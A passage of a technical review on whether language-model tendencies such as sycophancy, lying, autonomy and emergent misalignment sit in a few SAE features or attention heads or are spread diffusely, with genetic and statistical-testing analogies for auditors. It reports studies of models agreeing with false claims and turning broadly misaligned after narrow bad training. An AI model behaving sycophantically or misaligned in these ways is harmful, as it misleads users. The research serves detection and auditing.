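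Yap calls all five directions "extremely sparse" because less than 1 per cent of the dictionary accounts for half of each direction's squared length. This is fair relative to the dictionary, since a vector with random weights on all 16,384 features would need about 2,000 of them to reach half. But the row for tool use is very close to the row for a vector with random weights on 1,000 features, and few people would call a trait with 1,000 contributors concentrated. Autonomy's feature contributions fall off more steeply. Its top 48 features average about 1 per cent of the squared length each, the next 99 about 0.3 per cent, and the 87 that take the total from 90 to 95 per cent about 0.06 per cent.

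Squared length also makes a vector look more concentrated than a plain sum would, since a feature with a tenth of the weight counts for a hundredth as much. If we add up the sizes of the weights without squaring them, the top 48 autonomy features account for only about a third of the total. This estimate treats the weights within each band of the table as equal and ignores the last 5 per cent. If each feature's effect on behaviour is proportional to its weight, most of the effect comes from features outside the top 48.

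The size of the dictionary is also a poor standard of comparison, because many of the 16,384 features may never have been able to get a nonzero weight. Ridge regression gives a weight of exactly zero to any feature that is never active in the training examples, and these SAEs allow only 64 active features per token (96 in the one for deference). The limit of 64 also means that the 315 autonomy features can't all be active on the same token, so the probe must be using different features on different prompts.

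These results don't show that hundreds of features cause these traits. A ridge penalty spreads weight across features that are often active together, where another method might choose one of them. Some of the small weights are probably noise from fitting so many features to a few hundred pairs. A feature's weight in a probe may also have little to do with its effect on behaviour, as the probes for risk calibration and tool use suggest. Both use features from the same SAE at the same layer and predict their labels about equally well (R² values of 0.795 and 0.792), but their weights are almost perpendicular (a cosine of −0.017). Steering with the tool-use vector at three times its original length raised the average number of tool calls per task from 1.34 to 4.26, mostly web searches. Steering with the risk vector made the model ask the user fewer questions without doing anything else instead.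 In the risk-vector condition that Yap reports, 70 per cent of tasks ended without a tool call, compared with 38 per cent without steering.

Yap concludes that the risk direction predicts the trait without causing it. This may be right, but with 50 tasks per condition, an effect of 0.26 has a margin of error of about 0.4 either way, so the two vectors' effects on tool calls could be similar. The study also does not show that more concentrated vectors steer better. Yap suggests that the autonomy vector steered best because its signal was the most concentrated, but the tool-use vector, the least concentrated of the five, worked better than the vectors for persistence and risk calibration.

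The counts could also be too low. All five vectors made the model less likely to consult the user, and three clearly increased its other tool calls, although no two vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.09. If several nearly perpendicular directions shift the same disposition, more features can influence it than appear in any one vector's list. However, most of the vectors act at different layers, which makes their angles hard to compare. The measure of autonomy is also crude, because a task counts as autonomous whenever the model asks the user nothing, even if the model does nothing.

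### Sycophancy, lying and attention heads

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for sycophancy in attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Gemma 2 2B has 208 of them, and the largest Llama and Qwen models in the study have 5,120. Pandey measured how much each head's output changed when the user asserted a wrong answer instead of a right one, and how much it changed between plain true and false statements about other facts. In twelve open models from five companies, the heads that changed most were largely the same in both comparisons, with a median overlap of 67 per cent and a range from 40 per cent in Microsoft's Phi-4 to 87 per cent in Gemma 2 2B.

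The overlap is weak evidence about concentration, because Pandey fixed the length of the lists beforehand at the square root of the number of heads, which is 15 for the smallest model and 72 for the largest. The causal tests are better evidence. Silencing the 13 shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, which are 6 per cent of its heads, raised its sycophancy rate from 28 to 81 per cent but changed its accuracy at judging plain statements only from 69 to 70 per cent.

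In another test, Pandey silenced every head and restored the shared ones in order of importance. Two heads were enough to bring Gemma 2 2B back to its normal sycophancy rate. In Phi-4, restoring one head out of 1,600 raised the rate from 1 to 41 per cent, far above the intact model's rate of 1 per cent. So one head can have a large effect in a badly damaged model, but this is weak evidence about how the intact model works.

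Sycophancy rose when these heads were silenced, so they normally hold it back. Pandey's explanation is that they carry a signal that the claim is wrong, which other parts of the model can override. If so, the heads concentrated in Gemma 2 2B are a check on sycophancy, and the push towards agreement could be anywhere in the model. A comparison of two Llama models with the same base weights supports this. Meta's additional training cut the sycophancy rate from 39 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B to 3.5 per cent in Llama 3.3 70B, yet the two tasks still shared 51 of the top 72 heads, compared with 57 before. The training must have changed something else, which the study does not identify.

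The silencing test fails at this size. Replacing the outputs of the 57 shared heads in Llama 3.1 70B with their averages raised sycophancy by 3.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17, no different from the result for randomly chosen heads. In Llama 3.3 70B the rise was 3 points. Pandey attributes the second result to the model's low starting rate, but a low rate leaves plenty of room for an increase, and the rate rose by 27 points when Pandey removed a single direction from the activations. That direction was the average difference in activations between prompts with wrong and right user opinions.

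In the 70B models, one direction matters a great deal for sycophancy, but no small group of heads seems to be necessary. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, meaning that a few heads could produce the behavior on their own, and others take over when some are silenced. A diffuse cause, in which each head contributes a little and the effects add up, would also explain it. Silencing larger and larger random groups of heads would help to distinguish the two explanations. Sycophancy should change steadily if the cause is diffuse, but hardly at all until few heads are left if it is redundant.

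The apparent trend with model size rests on two closely related 70B models. The evidence for shared heads is also weaker than the headline figure suggests. When Pandey ranked heads in three smaller models by their individual causal effects, the top 15 for sycophancy and the top 15 for lying shared 10 heads in Gemma 2 2B and 11 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, but only 3 in Llama 3.1 8B.

The results also cover only one kind of sycophancy, agreement with false claims. When a user offers an opinion on a question with no factual answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, many of the same heads respond, but they write in a direction almost perpendicular to the one for factual errors. Counting the components behind agreement with false claims therefore doesn't show how many are behind agreement in general. Refusing harmful requests seems simpler, since researchers have found that in many chat models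 it depends largely on a single direction.

### Shared SAE features

Pandey repeated the comparison with SAE features in four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, with a dictionary of 65,536 features, 41 of the top 100 features for sycophancy were also in the top 100 for lying. Chance would give an overlap of about 0.15 features. As a control, Pandey made a third top-100 list, for judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. It shared 24 features with the sycophancy list and 32 with the lying list. Many of the 41 are therefore probably features for evaluating statements of any kind, or very active features, which tend to rank high on any such list.

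The number of shared features for sycophancy and lying depends on the length of the lists:

| Features on each list | Shared | Share of the list | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 0.002 |
| 50 | 12 | 24% | 0.04 |
| 100 | 41 | 41% | 0.15 |
| 200 | 94 | 47% | 0.6 |
| 500 | 229 | 46% | 3.8 |

Pandey presents these figures to show that the result does not depend on the cutoff, but they are also evidence of how widely the tendencies are spread across features. As the lists grow, the shared proportion rises to nearly half and stays there. If only the top few dozen features carried any signal, it would fall, because the lower ranks would be mostly noise. Features ranked in the hundreds therefore evidently carry something common to both tasks. It may not be specific to sycophancy or lying, because Pandey ran the film-review control only at a cutoff of 100.

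Pandey also trained ordinary probes on the activations and measured how much of each probe lies within the space spanned by the 41 shared features. That space contained 24 per cent of the sycophancy probe's norm (its length), compared with an average of 13.5 per cent in a permutation test, and 23 per cent of the lying probe's norm, compared with 11.7 per cent. The shared features therefore leave at least three quarters of each probe's norm unaccounted for. The true gap may be larger if measured by squared length, as Yap did. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 41 random directions would capture about 1 per cent of a vector's squared length, which is equivalent to 10 per cent of its length. The permutation results are close to 10 per cent, which suggests that Pandey's percentages refer to length. If they do, the shared features account for only about 6 per cent of the sycophancy probe's squared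 length. The 59 sycophancy features not shared with lying could account for more.

### OpenAI's misalignment features

Models trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as incorrect health advice, sometimes behave badly in unrelated conversations, which is known as emergent misalignment. In 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI traced this behaviour in GPT-4o to a few "persona" features for traits such as toxicity and sarcasm. They compared the model before and after the bad training, selected the features whose activity had changed most, and steered the model with each one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), also at OpenAI, point out in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that the features that change most are not necessarily the ones that cause the behaviour.

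They rank features by attribution instead. For a feature with direction d, the attribution at one token is

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on a given answer, which measures how a small change in the activation would affect that answer's probability. The score is high when the feature is more active than usual and this makes the answer more likely. It approximates the effect of resetting the feature to its average, without running the model again for each of the roughly two million features in a typical OpenAI dictionary. The approximation is poor if the gradient changes much between the feature's average and actual activation.

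Dupre la Tour and Mossing took a model trained on inaccurate health information, sampled 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts, and kept the 100 features whose attribution differed most between the good and bad answers. They then steered with each feature separately and had GPT-5 grade the results. Many of the 100 could make the misaligned model behave better or a normal model behave worse. They found the same in a second experiment, which used 148 pairs and a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't, a tendency close to sycophancy. In both experiments, ranking features by attribution found more that affected behavior than ranking them by change in activity.

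Of the features tested, steering with the same one caused the largest increase in both experiments, raising misaligned answers by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature, and it is associated with words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable".

These results suggest that the tendency is concentrated, in that a single feature can change the behaviour, but less so given that several features can. The team tested only the top-ranked features out of about two million, so others may also have this effect. Steering also pushes a feature well beyond its usual level, so it shows what the feature can do rather than how much it normally contributes. The attribution scores come closer to measuring the normal contribution. Adding up the scores of the top 100 features would give a rough idea of how much they account for, though some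 of the same effect would be counted twice where features have overlapping directions.

### From layers down to neurons

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, applied the same test to model parts of very different sizes. They paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that differ by a few words, such as a tutorial on making a bomb and one on making a book. They ran the model on the harmful prompt and replaced the activations in one part with those from the harmless prompt. They then measured the part's indirect effect, which is how far the model's next-token predictions moved towards the harmless case.

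In six Qwen and Llama models with one to seven billion parameters, replacing the activations of a whole late layer had a clear effect. So did replacing only those of a late layer's MLP block, the part that processes each token separately, with an effect of about 0.15 in Qwen2.5 7B. Replacing the activations of a few neighbouring neurons at a time had an average effect of only about 0.0001, and in most of the models no layer stood out significantly.

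Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that a "highly sparse set of neurons" controls harmful output. Their result doesn't support this, because replacing the few neurons in control should have had a large effect. A null result for every small group is closer to what a diffuse cause would produce, but it isn't good evidence for diffuseness either, since the reported figures are averages over all the groups in a layer. If a layer has a thousand groups and a total effect of 0.1, the average is 0.0001 whether one group has the entire effect or all of them share it equally. The distribution of effects within the layer would distinguish these two cases.

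The measure also picks up differences other than harmfulness, since a tutorial about books uses different words from one about bombs. Even a clear result would apply only to neurons, not to directions. The study does show that a component's effect can be obvious for a whole layer but undetectable for its smallest parts. A search for individual causes is least likely to succeed in that situation.

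### Counts depend on the dictionary and the training run

Yap's counts come from SAEs that were each trained once, and training the same SAE again can produce a rather different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of Top-K SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with a partner in the other, and counted it as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Only 30 per cent of features were shared for Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 features, and 42 per cent for the much smaller Pythia 160M with 32,000. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the others.

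Agreement between runs fell as dictionaries grew and as more features were active at once, and it rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement with L1 SAEs than with Top-K SAEs, and the 94 per cent agreement that Leask and colleagues found came from a smaller dictionary trained with an L1 penalty. Many features that appeared in only one run had clear and accurate descriptions, so a sensible label does not guarantee that a feature will appear in another run.

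The amount of training data has a similar effect. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features with a close match in the reference rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 29 per cent at 50 million. Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference's with the smaller samples.

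For diffuse tendencies, the features that matter most are those that don't reappear across SAE training runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 Top-K SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent of them. Longer training reduced this unstable group only to about 8 per cent. In SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, the group was under 1 per cent, but those SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately.

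Each unstable feature does very little, since switching them off harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than switching off a quarter as many stable features. But the unstable features from different runs lie in much the same subspace (the set of all activations that can be built from their directions). Gerasimov and colleagues think that each run finds the same region of activation space and divides it up differently. They showed how this could happen using artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The directions they learned for the 20 matched the true ones poorly and reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs, although the plane itself was partly reproducible.

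A diffuse tendency could likewise involve a different list of weak features in each run but a similar subspace. If so, a weak feature that fails to reappear is not necessarily noise. So far, though, there is no evidence that unstable features carry tendencies. Most unstable features in GPT-2 seem to detect surface patterns, and the word "substring" appears in 39 per cent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable features. A figure such as 48 or 315 is known to hold for only one dictionary. Repeating Yap's probes on several SAEs per layer would show whether the number of features, their identities and the space they span stay the same.

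### The omnigenic model

Geneticists have proposed an explanation for traits that have a few strong causes and a very large number of weak ones. Before large association studies existed, they did not know whether most genetic variation came from 5 to 20 places in the genome or from 100 or more, according to a 1989 review quoted in *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* (Sinnott-Armstrong, Naqvi and colleagues, 2021). Recent estimates for many traits exceed 10,000 variants, and it seems unlikely that all of them have a direct role in the biology of one trait.

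The omnigenic model, which Boyle and colleagues proposed in 2017, divides genes into two groups. Core genes affect a trait directly. Peripheral genes affect it only by changing the activity of core genes, through the networks in which genes regulate one another. These networks are so densely connected that almost any gene active in the relevant cells could have some effect. Each peripheral gene has a very small effect, but there are so many that together they account for most of the heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences.

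The model is hard to test on most diseases because nobody knows which genes are core. Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues therefore chose three substances in the blood whose biology is well understood: urate, a waste product that the kidneys remove; IGF-1, a protein involved in growth; and testosterone. They used data from about 300,000 people in the UK Biobank, a British health study. For urate they found 222 separate genetic signals, and six of the ten strongest were next to genes that move urate in and out of the kidneys. For IGF-1 they found 354, and eight of the most significant were in key parts of the known IGF-1 pathway.

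Yet these leading pathways explained only about 10 per cent of the heritability from measured variants, excluding one urate variant with an unusually large effect. Most of the rest came from roughly 10,000 background variants per trait, a number Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues consider conservative. Even a trait as simple as the level of a single molecule is therefore highly polygenic, which weakens the explanation that traits have many causes because they combine several processes, as diabetes combines problems with fats, body weight and insulin. That explanation is still a serious candidate for model tendencies, since sycophancy might well be a mixture of politeness, uncertainty and a habit of agreeing.

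The study supports only part of the omnigenic model. It shows that recognisable core genes exist and explain a small share of heritability, but not that the rest acts through networks, because there was too little data on how distant genes regulate one another in the relevant cells. *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks*, a review by Subirana-Granés, Hoffman and colleagues (2024), cites further work that is consistent with the model. In black poplar trees, for example, researchers needed both core and peripheral genes to predict traits accurately. The review also reports the main criticism, which is that there is no clear way to identify peripheral genes or measure their contribution. Without a way to do this, almost any highly polygenic trait will seem to fit the model.

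In a language model, the core might be a few late features that directly make phrases such as "you're right" more likely. The periphery would be the many earlier features that represent things like the user's tone, apparent expertise or choice of topic, and that affect how active the late features are. In an experiment that comes close to testing this, Pandey switched off 16 MLP blocks in Qwen2.5 72B, one at a time, and measured both the change in the shared heads' output along the sycophancy direction and the change in the model's preference for agreeing. Fourteen of the 16 blocks affected the heads, as expected in a densely connected network. But the size of that effect did not predict the change in preference (correlation −0.21, not significant), and some late blocks had large effects on the preference while hardly affecting the heads. So either the shared heads are not the core, or much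 of the influence bypasses the core.

The idea should be easier to test properly in models than in people, because researchers can change any feature, hold the suspected core features fixed, and see how much of the effect remains. They would have to do this for a broad sample of features, including weak ones, whereas studies so far have concentrated on the strongest candidates.

Subirana-Granés and colleagues note that natural selection acts most strongly against variants with large effects, which may be why core genes contribute so little to the differences between people. Ordinary training has no obvious equivalent, which is another reason the parallel with genetics could fail. Safety training might have a similar effect if it weakens the most conspicuous routes to bad behaviour first, but this is speculation.

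Heritability also measures only differences between people, so a gene that is identical in everyone contributes nothing to it, even if nobody could survive without that gene. Similarly, steering with OpenAI's "provocative" feature could strongly affect a model even if the feature explains very little of why the model answers one ordinary prompt badly and another well.

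## When many weak effects can be detected together

An auditor can sometimes show that weak features carry a signal without knowing which features they are. Suppose she has a set of contrastive pairs and an SAE with p features. For each feature she takes the difference in average activity between the two halves of the pairs and divides it by its standard error, which gives a z-score. If feature j has no connection with the tendency, its score zⱼ behaves like a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If it has one, the mean shifts to some other value μⱼ, which grows with the size of the difference and with the square root of the number of pairs. Statisticians call this the many-normal-means problem:

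zⱼ = μⱼ + noise, for j = 1, 2, …, p

The null hypothesis of a global test is that every μⱼ is zero, and the alternative is that at least one is not. A positive result means only that the two halves of the pairs differ on at least one feature in the dictionary, possibly for a reason unrelated to the tendency.

### Three global tests

The simplest global test uses the largest score,

M = max |zⱼ|

A z-score falls outside ±1.96 about 5 per cent of the time by chance, so 10,000 features with no signal will produce about 500 such scores. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the permitted rate of false alarms by the number of features. To keep the overall rate at 5 per cent, each of 10,000 features needs a score beyond ±4.57, which occurs by chance five times in a million. Most genetic association studies set their thresholds this way.

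The second test adds up the squares of all the scores:

Q = z₁² + z₂² + … + zₚ²

Without a signal, Q follows a chi-square distribution with mean p and standard deviation √(2p). A signal raises the mean by the sum of the μⱼ². *Global Testing Under Sparse Alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) explains that the analysis of variance (ANOVA), a standard method since the 1920s, reduces to the test based on Q when the noise level is known.

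The third test, higher criticism, comes from a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 of them are significant at the 5 per cent level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone should have produced 12.5. Tukey proposed turning this comparison into a score of its own. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, extended it from the 5 per cent level to a whole range of levels. Convert each z-score to a p-value, the probability that noise would produce a score at least as extreme, and let F(t) be the fraction of p-values at or below t. Then

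HC = the maximum over t of √p × (F(t) − t) / √(t(1 − t))

where t usually runs from 0 to 1/2. The psychologist's result gives −0.43 at the 5 per cent level. A large positive value at any level means that more features pass that level than chance would explain.

### An example with 10,000 features

Suppose there are 10,000 independent features and each test gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. In Case A, the means of 1,000 features shift by 0.8. In Case B, the means of three features shift by 7.

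| | Case A: 1,000 shifted by 0.8 | Case B: 3 shifted by 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest score, with Bonferroni | 12% | over 99.9% |
| Sum of squares | 99.7% | 27% |
| Average value of a sum with the true weights, in standard deviations | 25 | 12 |

In Case A, a shifted feature still needs noise to add 3.77 for it to reach 4.57, which happens about once in 12,000 tries. With 1,000 such features, the chance that at least one reaches 4.57 is about 8 per cent. The rest of the 12 per cent comes from false alarms among the other 9,000 features.

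The sum of squares needs to exceed about 10,234. In Case A, the shifts raise its mean from 10,000 by 1,000 × 0.64 = 640, which is 4.5 standard deviations. In Case B, the three features with huge signals raise the mean by only 147. That is about one standard deviation, because the sum also includes noise from the 9,997 features with no signal.

The last row of the table refers to a weighted sum,

T = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₚzₚ) / √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₚ²)

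which has a standard deviation of 1 whatever the weights. If each weight equals the true shift μⱼ, the mean of T is the square root of the sum of the μⱼ², or √640 ≈ 25 in Case A. The auditor doesn't know these weights, however, and would have to learn them from other data. Giving every feature the same weight would put T at 8 if all 1,000 shifts had the same sign, but at zero if half of them were negative. That is a real possibility for sycophancy, where features for praise might rise while features for doubt fall.

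Higher criticism does reasonably well in Case A, though worse than the sum of squares. About 576 features pass the 5 per cent level instead of the 500 expected by chance, which gives a score of 3.5. The best level gives a score of about 3.6 on average. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulated critical values for two versions of the test. For a dictionary of this size, the score in the original version has to exceed about 4.7, because a single very small p-value can produce a very high score by chance. A modified version skips p-values below 1/p, so its score only has to exceed about 3.2. The modified version therefore detects Case A at least 60 per cent of the time, while the original would probably miss it. In Case B the original version is practically certain to succeed, but the modified one would often fail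 because it skips the three p-values that matter.

These tests can be applied to the invented effect vectors from the start, where the dictionary had 16,384 features and every effect had a standard error of 0.05. The sum of squares detects the diffuse tendency, which has 1,000 effects of 0.032, about 71 per cent of the time. It detects the concentrated tendency equally often because both vectors have length 1 and the test depends only on length. The largest score would detect the concentrated tendency with near certainty. Four times as many prompts would halve the standard errors, and the sum of squares would then detect either tendency almost every time.

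### How many active features count as many

Arias-Castro and colleagues worked out which test is best for a given number of active features, meaning features with a nonzero effect. They write this number, out of p features, as p^(1−α), so α = 0 means every feature is active and α = 1 means only one is. For α up to 1/2, no test does essentially better than the sum of squares. Above 1/2, higher criticism is optimal. The largest score can fail completely where higher criticism succeeds when α is between 1/2 and 3/4, but it is equally good from 3/4 upwards.

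For dictionaries of various sizes, this gives the following dividing lines:

| Features in the dictionary | Sum of squares near-optimal above | Largest score optimal below |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 active | 10 active |
| 16,384 | 128 active | 11 active |
| 65,536 | 256 active | 16 active |
| 2,000,000 | 1,414 active | 38 active |

So whether a signal is dense or rare depends on the size of the dictionary. A signal of a thousand active features is dense in a dictionary of 10,000 but rare in a typical OpenAI dictionary of two million. In Yap's study of Qwen, 315 of the dictionary's 16,384 features account for 95 per cent of the autonomy vector's squared length, so the vector would count as dense if those weights reflect real differences.

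For rare signals there is also a limit on how weak the effects can be. Suppose that every active feature is shifted by the same amount,

A = √(2r ln p)

The quantity √(2 ln p), which is 4.29 for 10,000 features, is roughly the size of the largest score that noise produces, so r below 1 means that the active features do not stand out from the noise. The detection boundary is

ρ(α) = α − 1/2, for α between 1/2 and 3/4

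ρ(α) = (1 − √(1 − α))², for α from 3/4 to 1

If r is below ρ(α), every test becomes useless as p grows, even one designed with α and r known. The best test becomes perfect if r is above ρ(α). Yuri Ingster found this boundary in the 1990s. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above it and doesn't require knowing how many features are active or how strong they are. For a test that uses only the largest score, the second formula gives the boundary over the whole range, so this test needs stronger effects than higher criticism when α is below 3/4.

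Their proof also shows that when r is below 1/4, active features shifted by A are easiest to detect at scores around 2A rather than A. Few active features score that high, but noise produces scores around 2A so much more rarely than scores around A that the active features make up a larger excess relative to the random variation in the count. The very largest scores are less useful because they mostly come from features with no signal.

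The boundary describes the limit as p grows, and it is a poor guide to sample sizes. With 40 active features among 10,000 (α = 0.6), the formulas give a minimum shift of 1.36 for higher criticism and 1.58 for the largest score, but no test could reliably detect a shift of 1.36 in a dictionary of that size. At a shift of 2.5, the largest score succeeds 57 per cent of the time and the sum of squares 54 per cent, so the choice between them hardly matters. Simulations by Arias-Castro and colleagues with 10,000 and 100,000 features do support the general pattern. The sum of squares improved relative to the largest score as more features became active, and was clearly better when √p features were active. Higher criticism stayed competitive throughout.

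Higher criticism's advantage also depends on the effects being about equal in size. Arias-Castro and colleagues analysed a second model, in which the active effects are drawn from a normal distribution. In that model, using only the largest score works as well as higher criticism for every α above 1/2, because some effects will be large enough to detect individually. Real feature effects probably vary a good deal in size, so this model may be more relevant.

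### Higher criticism is a test for rare signals

Donoho and Jin built higher criticism for cases where the active features are too few to move an overall sum and too weak to stand out individually. Their review describes the evidence it is meant to detect as "diffuse, individually very weak and affecting a relatively small fraction" of the scores. This description is easy to misread, and people often recommend the test for signals spread over very many features.

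Dense signals follow a different rule. If S features are active, each with a shift of A in an unknown direction, the quantity that matters is

A²S / √p

As p increases, the sum of squares becomes a perfect test if this quantity grows without limit. If the quantity shrinks to zero, every test fails for α up to 1/2. In Case A it is 6.4. Individual shifts can be far below the noise level if there are enough of them. For example, if all 10,000 features were active, the sum of squares would succeed 95 per cent of the time with a shift of about 0.22 in each.

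The rule also shows that the same shifts are harder to detect in a larger dictionary. In Case A, the shifts add 640 to the sum of squares, which is 4.5 standard deviations with 10,000 features but only 0.3 with two million. If a wider SAE splits the same total signal among more features, without adding to it, the sum of squares becomes less likely to detect it.

Weak shifts are much easier to detect when their directions are known. *Large-Scale inference with block structure* (Kou and Walther, 2019) summarises the theory for shifts that are all positive, where detection depends on AS/√p. With S = 1,000 active features out of p = 10,000, this quantity reaches 1 at a shift of A = 0.1, whereas the rule for unknown directions requires a shift of 0.32.

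Higher criticism can detect dense signals if they are strong enough. *Optimal Detection of Heterogeneous and Heteroscedastic Mixtures* (Cai, Jeng and Jin, 2011) proved that it attains the detection boundary in both the sparse and the dense case. But this result describes what happens as p grows, and higher criticism can still be noticeably worse at any particular size, as in Case A. *Detectability of nonparametric signals* (2017) shows that higher criticism has no power in the limit against signals exactly on the dense boundary, although the best possible test has some. If a tendency is suspected to be diffuse, the sum of squares is the better first choice.

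### Detecting a signal without locating it

In Case A the auditor can be almost sure that there is a signal and still have very little idea which features carry it. If she ranks the features by the absolute size of their scores and keeps the top 100, about 31 will be active and 69 will be noise. That is better than the ten she would get by picking at random, but the list misses about 969 of the 1,000 active features.

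No other way of choosing would help much. Suppose she even knows that a tenth of the features are active and that each is shifted upwards by 0.8. Klaus and Strimmer (2011), in *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features*, give the score at which a feature is equally likely to be active or inactive,

z = A/2 + (1/A) ln((1 − ε)/ε)

where ε is the fraction of active features. Here it comes to 3.15. Calling every feature above this score active, and every other feature inactive, gives the fewest mistakes possible. It correctly picks out about nine active features, wrongly picks out about seven others and misses the remaining 991, which makes roughly 998 mistakes. Calling all 10,000 features inactive makes 1,000.

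A global test can average out noise over the whole dictionary, while a decision about one feature relies on a single noisy score. Hall and Jin (2008), in *Properties of Higher Criticism Under Strong Dependence*, rank three problems by difficulty: identifying which features are active is the hardest, estimating what proportion are active is easier, and detecting whether any are active is the easiest. Estimating the proportion may well be the most useful for a diffuse tendency, since it measures how widely the tendency is spread without requiring a list of the active features.

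Higher criticism can also be used to select features, by keeping every feature beyond the level at which the statistic reaches its maximum. Donoho and Jin recommend a version of this for choosing a classifier's features, where a few useless ones do little harm. But it is a bad way to decide which features to interpret. Klaus and Strimmer show that the cut-off stays finite even as the proportion of active features falls to zero, so in a large enough dictionary it will select some features when none are active.

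Wu, Sun and colleagues (2014), in *Detection Boundary and Higher Criticism Approach for Rare and Weak Genetic Effects*, argue that geneticists should accept this and test sets of variants, such as all those in one gene, before trying to find the individual variants responsible. More precise experiments can then concentrate on the sets that contain a signal. An auditor could similarly use a global test to decide whether a tendency deserves more data. Locating the features in Case A would take about 33 times as many contrastive pairs, because the shift would have to rise from 0.8 to 4.57 to give each active feature an even chance of passing the Bonferroni threshold.

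### Correlated features

The calculations above assume that the z-scores are independent. SAE features aren't, since the pieces of a split feature may be active on similar texts, and an absorbed feature is inactive exactly where another is active. When two features tend to be active on the same prompts, random variation in the choice of prompts moves their scores together.

As an extreme example, suppose that the 10,000 features are 1,000 groups of ten identical copies, so there are only 1,000 separate measurements. Without a signal, the sum of squares still averages 10,000, but its standard deviation rises from 141 to 447. An auditor who kept the old threshold of 10,234 would get false alarms about 30 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. If she raised the threshold to bring false alarms back to 5 per cent, her chance of detecting Case A would fall from 99.7 per cent to about 41 per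 cent, assuming that the active features make up 100 whole groups.

Much weaker correlations also matter if there are enough of them. The variance of the sum of squares is twice the sum of all the squared correlations, including each feature's correlation of 1 with itself. With 10,000 features, that sum has 100 million terms, so a correlation of 0.01 between every pair would double the variance compared with uncorrelated features. This correlation is 1/√p, where p is the number of features. Arias-Castro and colleagues require nearly all correlations to be below roughly the same limit for higher criticism to work when the number of active features is unknown, although each feature may be strongly correlated with a few others.

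The largest score is the safest of the three because the Bonferroni correction keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5 per cent however the scores are correlated. The correction can be much stricter than necessary, though. For example, if there were ten identical copies of each score, the true rate would be about 0.5 per cent.

Hall and Jin studied higher criticism on scores arranged in a sequence, with correlations that fade with distance. Short-range correlations made little difference. With strong long-range correlations, the test behaved as if the scores had been divided into blocks and only one score kept from each. It then needed more active features to detect an effect, by a factor of about the block length. A test using only the largest score was less sensitive than higher criticism when the scores were independent, but strong correlation affected it less.

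Correlation can also be useful if the auditor knows how the scores are correlated. Suppose every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5 because they all share one noisy component. Subtracting the average score from each removes that component and reduces the noise to 0.71 times its original size, making the shifts easier to see. In *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* (2009), Hall and Jin generalised this idea by transforming the scores with the inverse of the correlation matrix before applying higher criticism. They proved that the resulting test is optimal when the correlation between two scores depends only on the distance between them in a sequence, and that ordinary higher criticism is not. But an SAE's features have no such order, and with 10,000 of them there are about 50 million correlations to estimate, usually from a few hundred or a few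 thousand prompts.

The benefit also disappears if the goal is to find which features contribute to a behaviour in a joint regression, rather than which features differ between two groups. Arias-Castro and colleagues found that when all pairs of predictors have a correlation of 0.5, effects have to be 1.41 times as large to be detectable as when predictors are uncorrelated. This is because the separate contributions of features that rise and fall together are harder to distinguish.

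An auditor can calibrate the false alarm rate by building the no-signal distribution from the data. For contrastive pairs, the auditor can swap the labels within a random half of the pairs, recompute every z-score and the global test, and repeat this a thousand times. If the real result exceeds 99 per cent of the swapped ones, it is significant at about the 1 per cent level. Each swap moves a whole activation, which preserves the correlations between features. This method also does not assume that every score is exactly normal, which is doubtful for features active on only a handful of prompts.

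An example in Donoho and Jin's review shows how much the choice of null distribution can matter. They computed a higher criticism score of 6.1 for 3,571 genes in 38 leukaemia patients. The p-value was about 0.00005 when they compared this with simulated normal scores, but about 0.01, or 200 times as large, when they shuffled the patients' data instead. They shuffled each gene separately, which destroys the correlations between genes, so even 0.01 could be too low.

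### When the number of active features is unknown

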